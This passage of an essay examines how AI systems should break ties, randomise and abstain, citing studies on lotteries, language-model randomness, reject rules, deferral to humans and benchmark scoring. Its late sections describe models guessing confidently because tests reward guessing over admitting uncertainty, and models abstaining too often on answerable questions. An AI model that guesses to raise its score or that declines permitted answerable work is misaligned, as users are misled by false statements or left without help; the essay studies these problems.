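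This justifies picking, but it doesn't show that a coin toss is needed. A shopper who takes the nearest tin does nothing wrong, and an AI system that must use one of two equally good file names can take the first. Randomising in such cases is harmless but pointless. Tossing a coin also still involves picking, because somebody must decide which option is heads.

Unlike a tin, a patient who is passed over can have a complaint. In *Fairness* (1990), John Broome argues that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, where a claim is a reason to give someone a good because it is owed to that person. Two patients with equal claims to a single kidney cannot both have it, but a lottery can give them equal chances, which Broome regards as a partial substitute. He allows that a lottery may be right when claims are only roughly equal, which supports treating claims within some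 margin as tied. He also allows that other considerations can outweigh fairness, so a hospital need not hold a lottery every time patients have equal claims.

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, apply Broome's idea to algorithms. They argue that giving everyone with a claim a chance respects the claims of the people who end up with nothing. Suppose two patients tie for one kidney. An alphabetical rule excludes one of them as soon as the hospital knows their names, for a reason unrelated to their claims, while a lottery leaves both in contention until the draw. That seems a real difference in how the hospital treats them, although the chance may be worth little to the loser, who gets no kidney under either rule.

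The case against a fixed tie-breaker becomes stronger when many organisations use the same one. Suppose ten employers use the same screening model, and the same two applicants tie for a job at each one. If the model settles ties by list order, one applicant gets ten offers and the other gets none. With ten independent draws, a given applicant's chance of getting nothing is 1 in 1,024. Jain, Creel and Wilson add that favouring the same candidates everywhere can stop decision-makers from learning. A lender that always refuses the same marginal applicants, for instance, never finds out whether they would have repaid.

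This argument supports varying the choice more than it supports choosing at random. The employers could spread the offers just as well by taking turns, though people who knew the order could time their applications to suit it. Random draws must also be independent, because if all ten employers run the same random number generator from the same starting value, they will all get the same winner.

### Objections to drawing lots

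A lottery can hide a relevant difference between patients. Two patients may have near-identical scores because the model never received the test result that separates them, or because its designers left out something that matters. The small gap between the scores limits the harm from picking the wrong patient only if the scores are right. Before drawing lots, the hospital should therefore check whether it could get any information in time that would decide between them. The kidney pilot gives another reason to check, since many of the people who asked for a coin flip seemed to lean towards one patient. Checking won't reveal a consideration nobody has thought of, but a deterministic rule wouldn't account for it either.

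A lottery also lets officials avoid responsibility. Dwenger and colleagues proposed that some people like coin flips for this reason. People do remain responsible for holding the lottery, setting the margin and deciding who enters, as is usually said in reply, but an official who dreads hard decisions can set a generous margin and leave most of them to chance. Publishing how often cases go to a draw would make this visible.

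A patient who loses the draw can't appeal on the grounds that the number 2 should have been a 1. She can argue that she deserved a higher score, that the other patient didn't belong in the draw, or that someone drew twice, but only if the hospital kept the record in step 4. Even with a perfect record, nobody can tell her why the other patient deserved the kidney more, because there is no such reason, and a system that invented one would be worse than a system that gave none.

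### Why incomparability is harder than a tie

A single random pick between two incomparable options is as defensible as one between tied options, but a sequence of such picks can go wrong.

Suppose an assistant program manages a traveller's holiday booking. The traveller has a place on a walking tour with free lunches (A+). She prefers it to the same tour without lunches (A), but she can't rank either tour against a city break (B). On Monday the travel agency offers to swap A+ for B, and the assistant flips a coin and accepts. On Tuesday the agency offers to swap B for A, and the assistant flips again and accepts. The traveller now has the tour she started with, minus the lunches. Each flip looked reasonable, but together they had a one in four chance of leaving her with a booking she likes less than her original one.

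Exact ties can't produce this result, because any improvement breaks them. Ties within a margin can produce it, but the loss is at most twice the margin, because a larger improvement would break the tie. Incomparable options can stay incomparable through much larger changes, so the loss can be much larger too.

One remedy, which Elliott Thornley suggests in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), is never to choose an option that is worse than one you turned down earlier. The assistant may still swap A+ for B on Monday, but on Tuesday it must refuse to swap B for A, because it has already given up A+, which is better than A.

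In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson defends the principle that what it is rational to do now depends only on what can still happen. Thornley's rule conflicts with this principle. A second traveller might also hold the city break and get the same offer on Tuesday, but never have had the lunches. The rule allows her, but not the first traveller, to accept the offer, although they face the same options from here on. A defender of the rule can answer that the first traveller is carrying out a plan that, as a whole, would leave her with less than she could have kept. This answer is fairly convincing for a software assistant, because its user has to live with the result of the whole sequence.

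The rule also has practical drawbacks. The assistant must keep a record of every option it has rejected, and a language model that handles each request separately needs other software to store that record. If the city break falls through and only the plain tour is left, the rule needs an exception. Once the assistant has given up A+, it behaves as if the traveller preferred B to A, although she doesn't. As rejected options accumulate, it behaves more and more as if it had a complete ranking, partly set by a few early coin flips. An assistant that can foresee both offers could avoid some of this by choosing once at random between whole plans, "keep the tour" and "take the city break and stay with it".

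### Why a language model is a poor coin

The discussion so far assumes a reliable source of randomness. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can provide one. They asked four models, including Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-V3, to output 1 with a given probability and 0 otherwise. They tried 101 probabilities from 0 to 1, made 100 separate requests for each, and added up the 101 gaps between the requested probability and the actual share of 1s.

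The four models' totals, averaged over different wordings of the request, ran from 19.8 to 21.0, so a typical gap was about 20 percentage points. A perfect random device would score roughly 3, because 100 draws seldom match the target exactly. Wording strongly affected Llama's total, which was 25.4 when the prompt gave only the probability of a 1 and 12.5 in one version that gave both probabilities. The best wording differed from model to model, and longer reasoning didn't reliably help.

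The software that samples a model's tokens works well as a source of randomness, but it uses whatever probabilities training has produced. Writing "with equal probability" in the prompt doesn't set them to 50–50. When the model reasons first, the reasoning may determine the answer before the final draw. In one log, where the answer should have been 1 with 75 per cent probability, Llama proposed flipping three coins and answering 0 only if all three were heads. With real coins, 87.5 per cent of answers would be 1. Llama then assumed the flips were "tails, heads, tails" and answered 1.

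Models can also be too predictable. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) asked GPT-4o to answer heads with a probability of 30 per cent and tails with 70 per cent, and it answered tails every time.

Newer models still choose unevenly when told to choose at random. Gu and colleagues told Gemini models to act as a security patrol that inspects one of four servers, each with equal probability, so that an attacker could not gain by watching the pattern. Against uniform inspections, an attacker succeeds 75 per cent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected one server in 70 per cent of 1,024 calls and another about once, so an attacker who chose the neglected server would succeed 99.9 per cent of the time. Across the three models, the lowest success rate for such an attacker was 96.6 per cent. Changing the temperature didn't make the models' draws match the requested distributions.

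Post-training, which turns a model that predicts text into an assistant, may be part of the cause. When Gu and colleagues asked for a random digit, the base version of Qwen3-8B gave every digit a probability between 5 and 14 per cent. The post-trained version gave 66 per cent to one digit and 31 per cent to another. OLMo 3, from a different developer, showed a similar contrast.

### Verbalized rejection sampling

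Xiao and colleagues propose a correction based on rejection sampling, a standard statistical method. Ordinary code flips a fair coin and passes the result to the model, which accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the code flips again.

Suppose the user wants a 1 with probability *p* and the code proposes a 1 with probability *q*. The method computes *M*, the larger of *p*/*q* and (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). It accepts a proposed 1 with probability *p*/(*Mq*) and a proposed 0 with probability (1 − *p*)/(*M*(1 − *q*)).

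For *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.5, *M* is 1.4. The model should accept every 0 and 43 per cent of the 1s. Out of 1,000 proposals, about 500 are 0s and 500 are 1s. The model accepts all the 0s and 214 of the 1s, so 30 per cent of the 714 accepted values are 1s.

The model still has to make a random decision, which it does badly, but the method reduces the effect of its errors. If the model accepts 53 per cent of the 1s instead of 43, the share of 1s rises from 30 to about 35 per cent, so a ten-point error shrinks to about five. Half the proposals are 0s, which the model should accept every time, and models made few mistakes when the correct decision was certain.

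Llama's total error fell from 19.8 to 6.1. Xiao and colleagues also tested the prompt without the outside coin, by always proposing a 1. The error was then 11.9, so some of the gain came from the wording. They can't fully explain why the wording helped. The model usually left *M* out of its calculation, and telling it to include *M* raised the error to 7.4 with the coin and 18.5 without it.

The method doesn't help with a tie between two options. If *p* and *q* are both 0.5, *M* is 1 and the model should accept every proposal. The outside coin alone then determines the outcome, and the model can only make the result worse. Xiao and colleagues agree that an outside sampler is more efficient when one is available. They intend their method for systems that work purely in language, although it still needs a source of proposals.

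### String Seed of Thought

Misaki and Akiba's method needs no outside randomness. It prompts the model to write a random-looking string and then compute its choice from the string. One common computation adds up the characters' numerical codes and takes the remainder after dividing by the number of options. In ASCII, "k7Qz" gives 107 + 55 + 81 + 122 = 365. With three options, the remainder is 2, which selects the third option if the numbering starts at 0.

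Adding up the codes of many characters cancels much of their bias. Suppose a model writes a character with an odd code 70 per cent of the time. A choice between two options based on whether one character's code is odd or even would split 70 to 30. If the characters are independent, the sum of four codes is odd 48.7 per cent of the time, and the sum of eight is odd 49.97 per cent of the time.

Misaki and Akiba asked each of five models for 100 fair coin flips at a time and repeated this ten times. The table gives the average distance from a 50–50 split, in percentage points, for four of the models.

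| Source of the flips | Plain request | With a string |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2 | 6.3 |
| GPT-4o | 16.6 | 8.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9.8 | 6.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| Pseudo-random number generator | 4.9 | – |

QwQ-32B was already about as good as the generator and became slightly worse, which could be chance. But Misaki and Akiba found that 947 of 1,000 strings it generated began with "7". In 50 cases the model based its choice on the first character alone. Of those strings, 45 began with "7", and they led to 43 tails and 2 heads. In a harder task with nine options, DeepSeek-R1 improved with longer strings up to about 24 characters and then got worse, which Misaki and Akiba attribute to arithmetic errors.

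A later test of String Seed of Thought gave less encouraging results. In *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.5-9B to write multiple-choice questions with the correct answer equally often in each of four positions. With a plain request, 64 per cent of the correct answers were in position C and 3 per cent in A. String Seed of Thought improved this to 38 and 15 per cent, still far from the target of 25. They also asked five models for a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Four did better with the method than with a plain request, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse.

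Guo and colleagues conclude that a single string is fundamentally unreliable, because all six models they examined favoured some characters. Kimi K2.5 used only 29 of the 95 available. This preference alone is limited evidence, since adding up the character codes can cancel it. A more serious problem is that Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly began its strings with the same eight characters in separate requests, and similar strings can repeatedly produce the same choice. The comparison may also have been slightly unfair to the method, because Guo and colleagues used 16-character strings and were promoting a competing method.

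In the rival method, the model writes two strings and compares them position by position, recording a 1 wherever the first string's character has the higher code and a 0 otherwise. If the model uses some characters more often than others, but does so equally in both strings, each string is equally likely to have the higher character and the preference cancels out. Matching characters leave a small bias towards 0. If 4 per cent of positions match, a 1 comes up 48 per cent of the time. In the multiple-choice task, this method put 24 to 26 per cent of the answers in each position. Guo and colleagues still warn against using it for security or where money is directly at stake, because someone who knows the prompt may be able to predict the strings.

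Training can improve the model's own draws. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models on requests for a random number from a stated distribution. The models' error on new distributions typically fell by a factor of two to four, though some models became worse at arithmetic. Baldelli and colleagues want models to have this ability because a request for "a random city" doesn't include a list of options that a random number generator could pick from. For a tie, step 2 of the procedure produces that list.

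### Drawing outside the model

Ordinary software can draw from that list without the model, which avoids biased strings and faulty arithmetic and takes almost no computing. Misaki and Akiba found that their method beat calls to an outside generator, but this was in tasks such as writing varied stories, where the model has to turn randomness into ideas. Many of the calls also failed because the model got a function's name or inputs wrong. Neither problem arises when a program draws a number from 1 to 3.

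Letting the model write the code for the draw is riskier. A pseudo-random number generator computes its output from a starting value called a seed, so the same seed always gives the same output. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models run code, the "random" results became deterministic, probably because the environment used the same seed for each new run. Telling the models to take the seed from the current time solved this for Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 didn't always follow the instruction. Draws made at almost the same moment could still produce certain numbers more often than others.

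If the model must output the result itself, the software can put a random number in the prompt. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters converted random numbers between 0 and 1 into uniformly distributed digits. For example, with three tied patients numbered 0 to 2, multiplying 0.64 by three gives 1.92, which rounds down to patient 1.

If people may contest a draw, they also need to be able to check it, which they can't do with a private random number. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, has published a method for selecting a committee from volunteers. The organisers first publish a numbered list of the volunteers and name sources of randomness that nobody involved controls, such as a future lottery result. After the lottery, anyone can put its numbers into the published formula and confirm who was selected. A school allocating places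 or an agency awarding grants could use the same method, but a hospital deciding which of two patients gets a kidney can't wait for a lottery result.

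## When abstaining is better than choosing

Drawing lots settles a choice between two patients but doesn't show whether one was the better candidate. If a test or a committee could determine that in time, an AI system may do better to abstain.

### Questions with a right answer

In 1957, C. K. Chow derived the standard rule for abstaining, according to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019). His better-known article, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), describes the general relation between how often a system errs and how often it abstains.

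Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *k* points. If a model's answer has probability *p* of being correct, its expected score is *p* − *k*(1 − *p*). This is positive when *p* exceeds *k*/(*k* + 1), so the model should answer above that confidence threshold and abstain below it. At the threshold, it may do either, as Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) note in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*.

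An examiner who wants a threshold of *t* can set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*). The table applies three thresholds to a model that is 80 per cent likely to be right.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for an error | Expected score from answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 | answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.8 − 1.8 = −1.0 | abstain |

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) proposes stating such thresholds in the instructions of AI tests. It lists a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75, but the formula gives 3, as *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) points out. A penalty of 2 would lower the threshold to 67 per cent.

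Scoring rules that look different can set the same threshold. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and multiplying by 4 gives 1, 0 and −3, which is the middle row of the table. In another common version, the model loses *c* points for declining and 1 point for an error, so it answers when *p* exceeds 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of *c* = 0.2, which sets the threshold at 0.8. Scores of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −4 for an error set the same threshold.

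Many organisations can't quantify the harm of abstaining but do know how many cases their staff can review. Franc and colleagues prove that the best policy still answers the cases with the lowest expected error, declines those with the highest, and randomises at the boundary if necessary. Suppose staff can review 20 of every 100 cases, so coverage must be 80 per cent. If the model is 95 per cent likely to be right on 60 cases and 70 per cent likely on the other 40, it should answer all 60 and a random half of the 40. It will make about nine errors in its 80 answers.

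All this assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a scoring rule gives a model an incentive to abstain but doesn't ensure that it can estimate its chance of success accurately. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, a model that reports 80 per cent confidence but is right only 60 per cent of the time loses an average of 0.6 points per answer, while abstaining would score zero. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule doesn't give the best balance of errors and abstentions when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer.

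The best response to low confidence depends on its cause. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity from novelty. A case is ambiguous if, for example, the recorded features don't determine the answer. Two kidney patients with the same age, drinking habits and number of dependants may live for very different lengths of time. More records of only those three features wouldn't help a model predict which patient will live longer, but another blood test might. A novel case is unlike anything in the training data. A model can be confident and wrong about such a case, so a confidence threshold may not catch it, but a separate check of how closely the case resembles the training data might.

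### Why the rule fails for ties

If the probability that A is better than B is 0.5, a model that needs a probability of at least 0.75 to choose will abstain. Abstaining is sensible if A and B are treatments and one of them would kill the patient, but it wastes time if they are two names for a file. Chow's rule treats both cases the same way because it assigns every error the same penalty.

The missing quantity is how much better one option might be. Let *D* be the value of A minus the value of B, which the chooser doesn't know for certain. A chooser who must decide now should take the option that is better on average, which is A if E[*D*], the average of *D*, is above zero. Measured from the value of B, this earns max(E[*D*], 0). A chooser who could learn *D* first would take A whenever *D* was positive and B otherwise, and would earn E[max(*D*, 0)] on average. The value of finding out is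 the difference:

E[max(*D*, 0)] − max(E[*D*], 0)

Suppose *D*, the value of option A minus the value of option B, is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Relative to B, choosing now earns 0 on average and learning *D* first earns 1 half of the time, so the information is worth 0.5. If *D* is +100 or −100, the information is worth 50. The probability that A is better is 0.5 in both cases, but if asking an expert costs 5, the system should ask only in the second. In the first, it should pick an option, at random if fairness calls for it.

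The value of asking depends on how far apart the true scores might be, which the estimates alone don't show. For an exact tie, *D* is known to be zero, so asking is worth nothing. If the hospital is sure that two patients differ by no more than half a point, finding out which has the higher true score is worth at most a quarter of a point. But two patients with estimated scores of 10 and 9.8 may be far apart if each estimate could be wrong by 5 points.

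The option more likely to be better can even be the wrong choice. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that A is better by 1 and a 10 per cent chance that B is better by 20. The average of *D* is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so the system should choose B, although A is probably better. Finding out which option is better would add 0.9 on average, which doesn't justify losing 5 to do so.

#### Fallible advisers and harmful delays

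The formula assumes that the person asked will know the answer. When *D* is equally likely to be +100 or −100, an adviser who is right with probability *r* is worth 50(2*r* − 1), so one who is right 80 per cent of the time is worth 30. If asking reduces the payoff by 5, an adviser who is right less than 55 per cent of the time isn't worth asking.

An adviser is worth less when the model already has a view. Suppose the model is 80 per cent sure that A is better than B by 100, and that otherwise A is worse by 100. An adviser is right 80 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent of the model's. If the adviser recommends B, the odds become 50–50. The advice can never give the model a reason to prefer B, so it is worth nothing. An adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time would be worth 10, or less if it tended to make the same mistakes as the model.

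Delay makes abstaining less worthwhile. Suppose the adviser worth 30 charges 5, and each hour of waiting reduces the value of the transplant by 3 points, whoever receives it. If the answer takes eight hours, the fee and the lost value total 29, so asking is just worthwhile. If it would take nine hours, they total 32, and the hospital should choose immediately. The committee may also fail to answer in time, in which case neither patient gets the kidney. A system that abstains in urgent cases therefore needs a deadline and a fallback, such as a lottery.

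Chow's scoring gives every abstention 0 points, but the value of abstaining depends on what happens next. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this with a method that stops a language model partway through its reasoning once the estimated chance of a correct final answer falls below the value of handing over to a person or a stronger model. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, the small model Phi-3 was right 16 per cent of the time. When it abstained on 90 per cent of the problems, 64 per cent of its remaining answers were correct, compared with 34 per cent for other methods of deciding when to stop. Abstaining this often makes sense only if the person or stronger model can handle all the problems passed on.

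### When there is no fact to find

The formula also assumes that there is a *D* to discover. In the choice between the younger patient and the older parent, the committee may know every relevant medical fact and still find neither claim better. Asking someone else then can't reveal a better option, so any case for abstaining has to rest on something other than gaining information.

One such reason is authority. The holiday traveller who can't rank a walking tour against a city break may pick either without owing anybody a justification. Her assistant program doesn't have that authority, so it should ask her if it can. No single person has this authority over who gets a kidney, but a hospital committee may have it on behalf of the public. People can also delegate authority in advance, which weakens this argument for abstaining. If the committee meets once, at a cost of 500, to decide how much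 weight dependants should have, and the system applies the decision to 200 cases, the cost is 2.5 per case. The committee would still need to see cases it didn't foresee.

Accountability is another reason to defer to a person. A committee member can explain a decision and lose the post over it, which a model can't do in the ordinary sense. But deferral doesn't guarantee that the accountable person has real control. Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how people with little control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails. A doctor who gets two minutes for each deferred case is in much the same position. Accountability is therefore a good reason to defer only if the person has the time and power to decide.

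Respect for disagreement is another reason to abstain on contested moral questions. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argues that citizens should settle the most basic political questions with reasons that others can reasonably accept, without relying on one contested view of how to live. He was writing about laws the state enforces, whereas a user can ignore a model's advice. Even so, a single model that gives millions of people the same verdict on euthanasia has more influence than any individual adviser.

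Michael Sandel argues in *Democracy's Discontent* (1996) that setting a moral question aside isn't always neutral. His example is the debates of 1858, in which Stephen Douglas wanted the national government to take no position on slavery and let each territory decide. Abraham Lincoln answered that this policy made sense only to someone who didn't think slavery was wrong. Disagreement alone is therefore a poor test for when a model should abstain. People have disagreed about questions that now seem to have a clear answer, and a model that abstained whenever opinion was split would have abstained on slavery.

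Abstaining also has consequences, which usually favour the status quo. If a family asks whether to move a grandmother into a care home and the assistant won't say, she will probably stay where she is. If nobody allocates the kidney, it goes to waste. Defenders of abstention can reply that a recommendation has consequences too, and that the family remains free to act. That reply works for the family but not for the kidney, because wasting it is worse than giving it to either patient.

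Abstention also moves the burden of the decision to someone else. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) reports an argument by Banerjee and colleagues that a model which defers gives no help with the cases it passes on, so the human expert must handle the hardest ones alone. A model can avoid some of this by helping without giving a verdict. In a choice between a younger patient and a parent, it could say that the younger patient comes first if years of life matter most and the parent does if dependants matter most. This answer tells the user what the decision depends on. The model's choice of considerations may still influence the user, though less openly than a verdict would.

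These arguments favour different responses in different settings. An assistant should usually leave a personal choice to the person it affects. For repeated public decisions, asking the responsible body for a policy makes more sense than deferring every case. When a decision can't wait and no policy covers it, as when a donated kidney would otherwise go to waste, choosing at random between the incomparable options is better than abstaining.

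### Learning to defer

Chow's rule depends only on the model's chance of error, while learning to defer also takes into account the human's. Suppose a model is 70 per cent likely to read a scan correctly and the radiologist is 60 per cent likely to read scans of this kind correctly. A confidence threshold of 0.75 would send the scan to the radiologist, even though the model is more likely to be right. If the model's chance is instead 90 per cent and the radiologist's is 98 per cent, the model should defer despite its high confidence, provided the gain of eight percentage points is worth the radiologist's time.

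The possible gain from handing a decision to a person depends on whether the person and the AI make different mistakes. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) studies the task of deciding whether an animal is present in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. The AI was right 97.2 per cent of the time and an individual volunteer 96.1 per cent. At least one of them was right 99.4 per cent of the time, which is the highest accuracy that choosing between their answers could have reached.

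No real system can determine in advance whether the model or the human will be right, so it has to estimate this from past cases. Pesenti and colleagues tested three methods. The first defers when the model's confidence is low, as Chow's rule does. The second trains another model to predict human errors and compares the two models' confidence. The third trains the prediction and the decision to defer together.

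All three methods deferred rare conditions disproportionately. In a set of chest X-rays, only 3.2 per cent of the training images showed a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). When Pesenti and colleagues set the methods to defer about a tenth of all cases, the methods deferred 38 to 48 per cent of the pneumothorax cases. This may be reasonable, because a model is less accurate on conditions that are rare in its training data. But it gives the radiologist an unusual mix of cases, and estimates of human error from ordinary work may not hold for it.

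### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one. An engineer can build it on top of almost any model that outputs probabilities:

1. Take some past cases with known answers that the model did not train on, say 99 of them.
2. For each case, compute 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A high score means that the model was badly surprised.
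3. For a 90 per cent guarantee, sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. For a new case, return every answer whose score is at most 0.7, which means every answer with a probability of at least 0.3.

If the model gives A 55 per cent, B 42 per cent and C 3 per cent, the set is {A, B}, and the system can abstain because the set has more than one answer. If the model gives A 90 per cent, the set is {A}. The set has at least a 90 per cent chance of containing the correct answer, as long as the new case comes from the same source as the old ones. The model's probabilities don't need to be accurate, although a poor model will produce larger sets. Statisticians call this guarantee "coverage", though the word can also mean how often a model answers.

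The 90 per cent guarantee is an average over all cases, so fewer than 90 per cent of the single answers may be right. Suppose that in 100 cases with two possible answers, the system returns one answer 80 times and both answers 20 times. Returning both always includes the correct answer, so if the system misses it ten times overall, all ten misses are among the 80 single answers, an error rate of 12.5 per cent. A system that abstains instead of returning both answers therefore needs a separate error calculation for the answers it gives. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses conformal prediction to obtain error guarantees for such classifiers.

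When people disagree about the answer, what the guarantee means depends on which answer the engineer recorded as correct. If the engineer recorded the majority's answer, the set contains that answer at least 90 per cent of the time, but it may be just {A} even when 49 per cent of people chose B. If the engineer recorded the answer of one randomly chosen person, the set contains a random person's answer at least 90 per cent of the time. On a question that splits people 60 to 40, a set with only one answer would leave out at least 40 per cent of them.

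Neither version shows which answer is right. The second could also exclude the same minority every time. If one person in ten holds an unusual view on every question, sets that never include that view still meet a 90 per cent guarantee.

### How people decide after a model abstains

Abstaining helps only if the people who take over decide well. The experiments below all use questions with better and worse answers, so they offer little guidance about value questions.

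People may stop abstaining when an AI system always gives an answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested this in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, using questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Access to the advice alone nearly eliminated people's willingness to suspend judgement. People with access were right about a third as often as those without it, yet nearly twice as confident. Rewarding accuracy and penalising mistakes reduced the effect but didn't remove it. A model that abstained on such questions might make people more willing to admit ignorance, although the experiment didn't test that.

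Telling people that a model has abstained can improve their judgement. Bondi and colleagues showed 198 people 80 wildlife photographs on which an AI had deferred. Participants were right 58.4 per cent of the time when they saw only the photograph and 61.9 per cent when a message also told them that the AI had deferred. The researchers suspect that the message made people concentrate harder, but they didn't measure effort.

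Showing people the AI's prediction reduced their accuracy from 60.2 to 57.8 per cent on average. The drop came from photographs the AI got wrong, where people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9 per cent of the time. Designers should therefore be cautious about having an abstaining system show its best guess.

The experiment also shows the limits of deferral. Without seeing the AI's prediction, people correctly judged 66.3 per cent of the photographs that the AI got right but only 50.5 per cent of those it got wrong, so they did no better than a coin flip where help was needed. The earlier calculation of an adviser's value assumed independent errors, an assumption that would overstate the human reviewers' usefulness here.

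In a medical study, AI abstention changed the kind of mistake clinicians made. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, so the AI could give a prediction for one condition and abstain on another. The table covers the conditions on which the AI's prediction was usually wrong.

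| | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferring prevented the unneeded treatments that wrong predictions had encouraged, but clinicians missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took "the model defers to you" as a sign that the condition was absent, although all of them had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. Alternatively, the predictions for the other conditions may have distracted them. In an exploratory comparison, clinicians who had used AI tools before missed 2 percentage points more treatments when the model deferred than when they worked alone, compared with 13 points for the rest.

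The three cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain part of the increase in missed treatments. The researchers also used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A real system would have to estimate which predictions were wrong, and would let some of them through. Still, the study casts doubt on the assumption, common in evaluations of these systems, that people decide after a deferral as they would without any AI.

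The mix of deferred cases also affects how well people judge them. Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxies as smooth or not smooth. People recognised 72 per cent of the smooth galaxies when these made up half of the images, but only 62 per cent when they made up nine tenths. Recognition of galaxies that weren't smooth also fell when those were the majority. People apparently expected a more even mix and, after a long run of identical answers, switched when they shouldn't have. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning reviewers that the mix may be uneven, but they haven't tested whether a warning helps.

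An abstention can also affect how people treat later advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people a series of financial decisions. For one group, the AI withheld advice on two randomly chosen questions. Everyone received good advice on the last two questions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option. Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, the switching rate was 53.3 per cent after abstentions, compared with 38.2 per cent with constant advice. Among the others, it was 68.1 per cent after abstentions and 73.4 per cent with constant advice, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

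Wolczynski and colleagues think that abstaining spared the self-rated experts the effort of weighing every recommendation against their own opinion. Another possible explanation is that confident people in the comparison group became less receptive because the AI had contradicted their sound choices. In cases where the first group got no advice, the AI recommended a particular good option to the comparison group, even to people who had already chosen an equally good one.

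## Whether models abstain when they should, and how they are trained to

A confidence threshold is useful only if a model abstains when its confidence falls below it, and most tests of language models give developers little reason to train models to do so. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares these tests to exams that give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess never scores lower than a blank.

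Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 10 per cent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Model A answers the 60 and replies "I don't know" to the rest, while model B guesses. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nothing, B scores about 64 to A's 60, but makes about 36 false statements. A developer who chooses training methods by this score will tend to produce models like B.

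Better training data can't remove the need to abstain, because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* predicts that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained only to predict text will get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. According to OpenAI's summary of the paper, a model can still avoid these errors by abstaining when it is uncertain.

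The paper recommends that the main existing tests state a threshold *t* in their prompts, because a few extra tests of honesty can't outweigh many that reward guessing. In the version used for *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns *t* and an error earns 0. At *t* = 0.75, model A would score 60 + 30 = 90 and model B would still score 64.

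The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in current models comes from test scores, or that models will follow a threshold when given one. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold *t* rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored lower than a model that always abstained would have.

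### Questions that have no good answer

Abstaining is easiest to judge when a definite answer would be wrong whoever gave it. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 such questions, along with answerable ones to catch models that abstain too much. They distinguish six kinds (the examples here are simplified):

- Answer unknown: is there life on other planets?
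- False premise: when did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?
- Stale: who is the prime minister, if the office has changed hands since the model's training?
- Subjective: is it better to live in a city or a village?
- Underspecified context: Ann gave away half her apples, so how many has she left?
- Underspecified intent: how big is Springfield, when several towns have that name?

The researchers made unanswerable maths and science problems by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary ones. They counted a reply as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, pointed out the flaw in the problem or answered only in part. A small language model classified the replies and agreed with human labels 88 per cent of the time.

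The 20 models abstained on nearly all of one set of questions with unknown answers and on almost none of one medical set. Model size barely mattered. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did about equally well.

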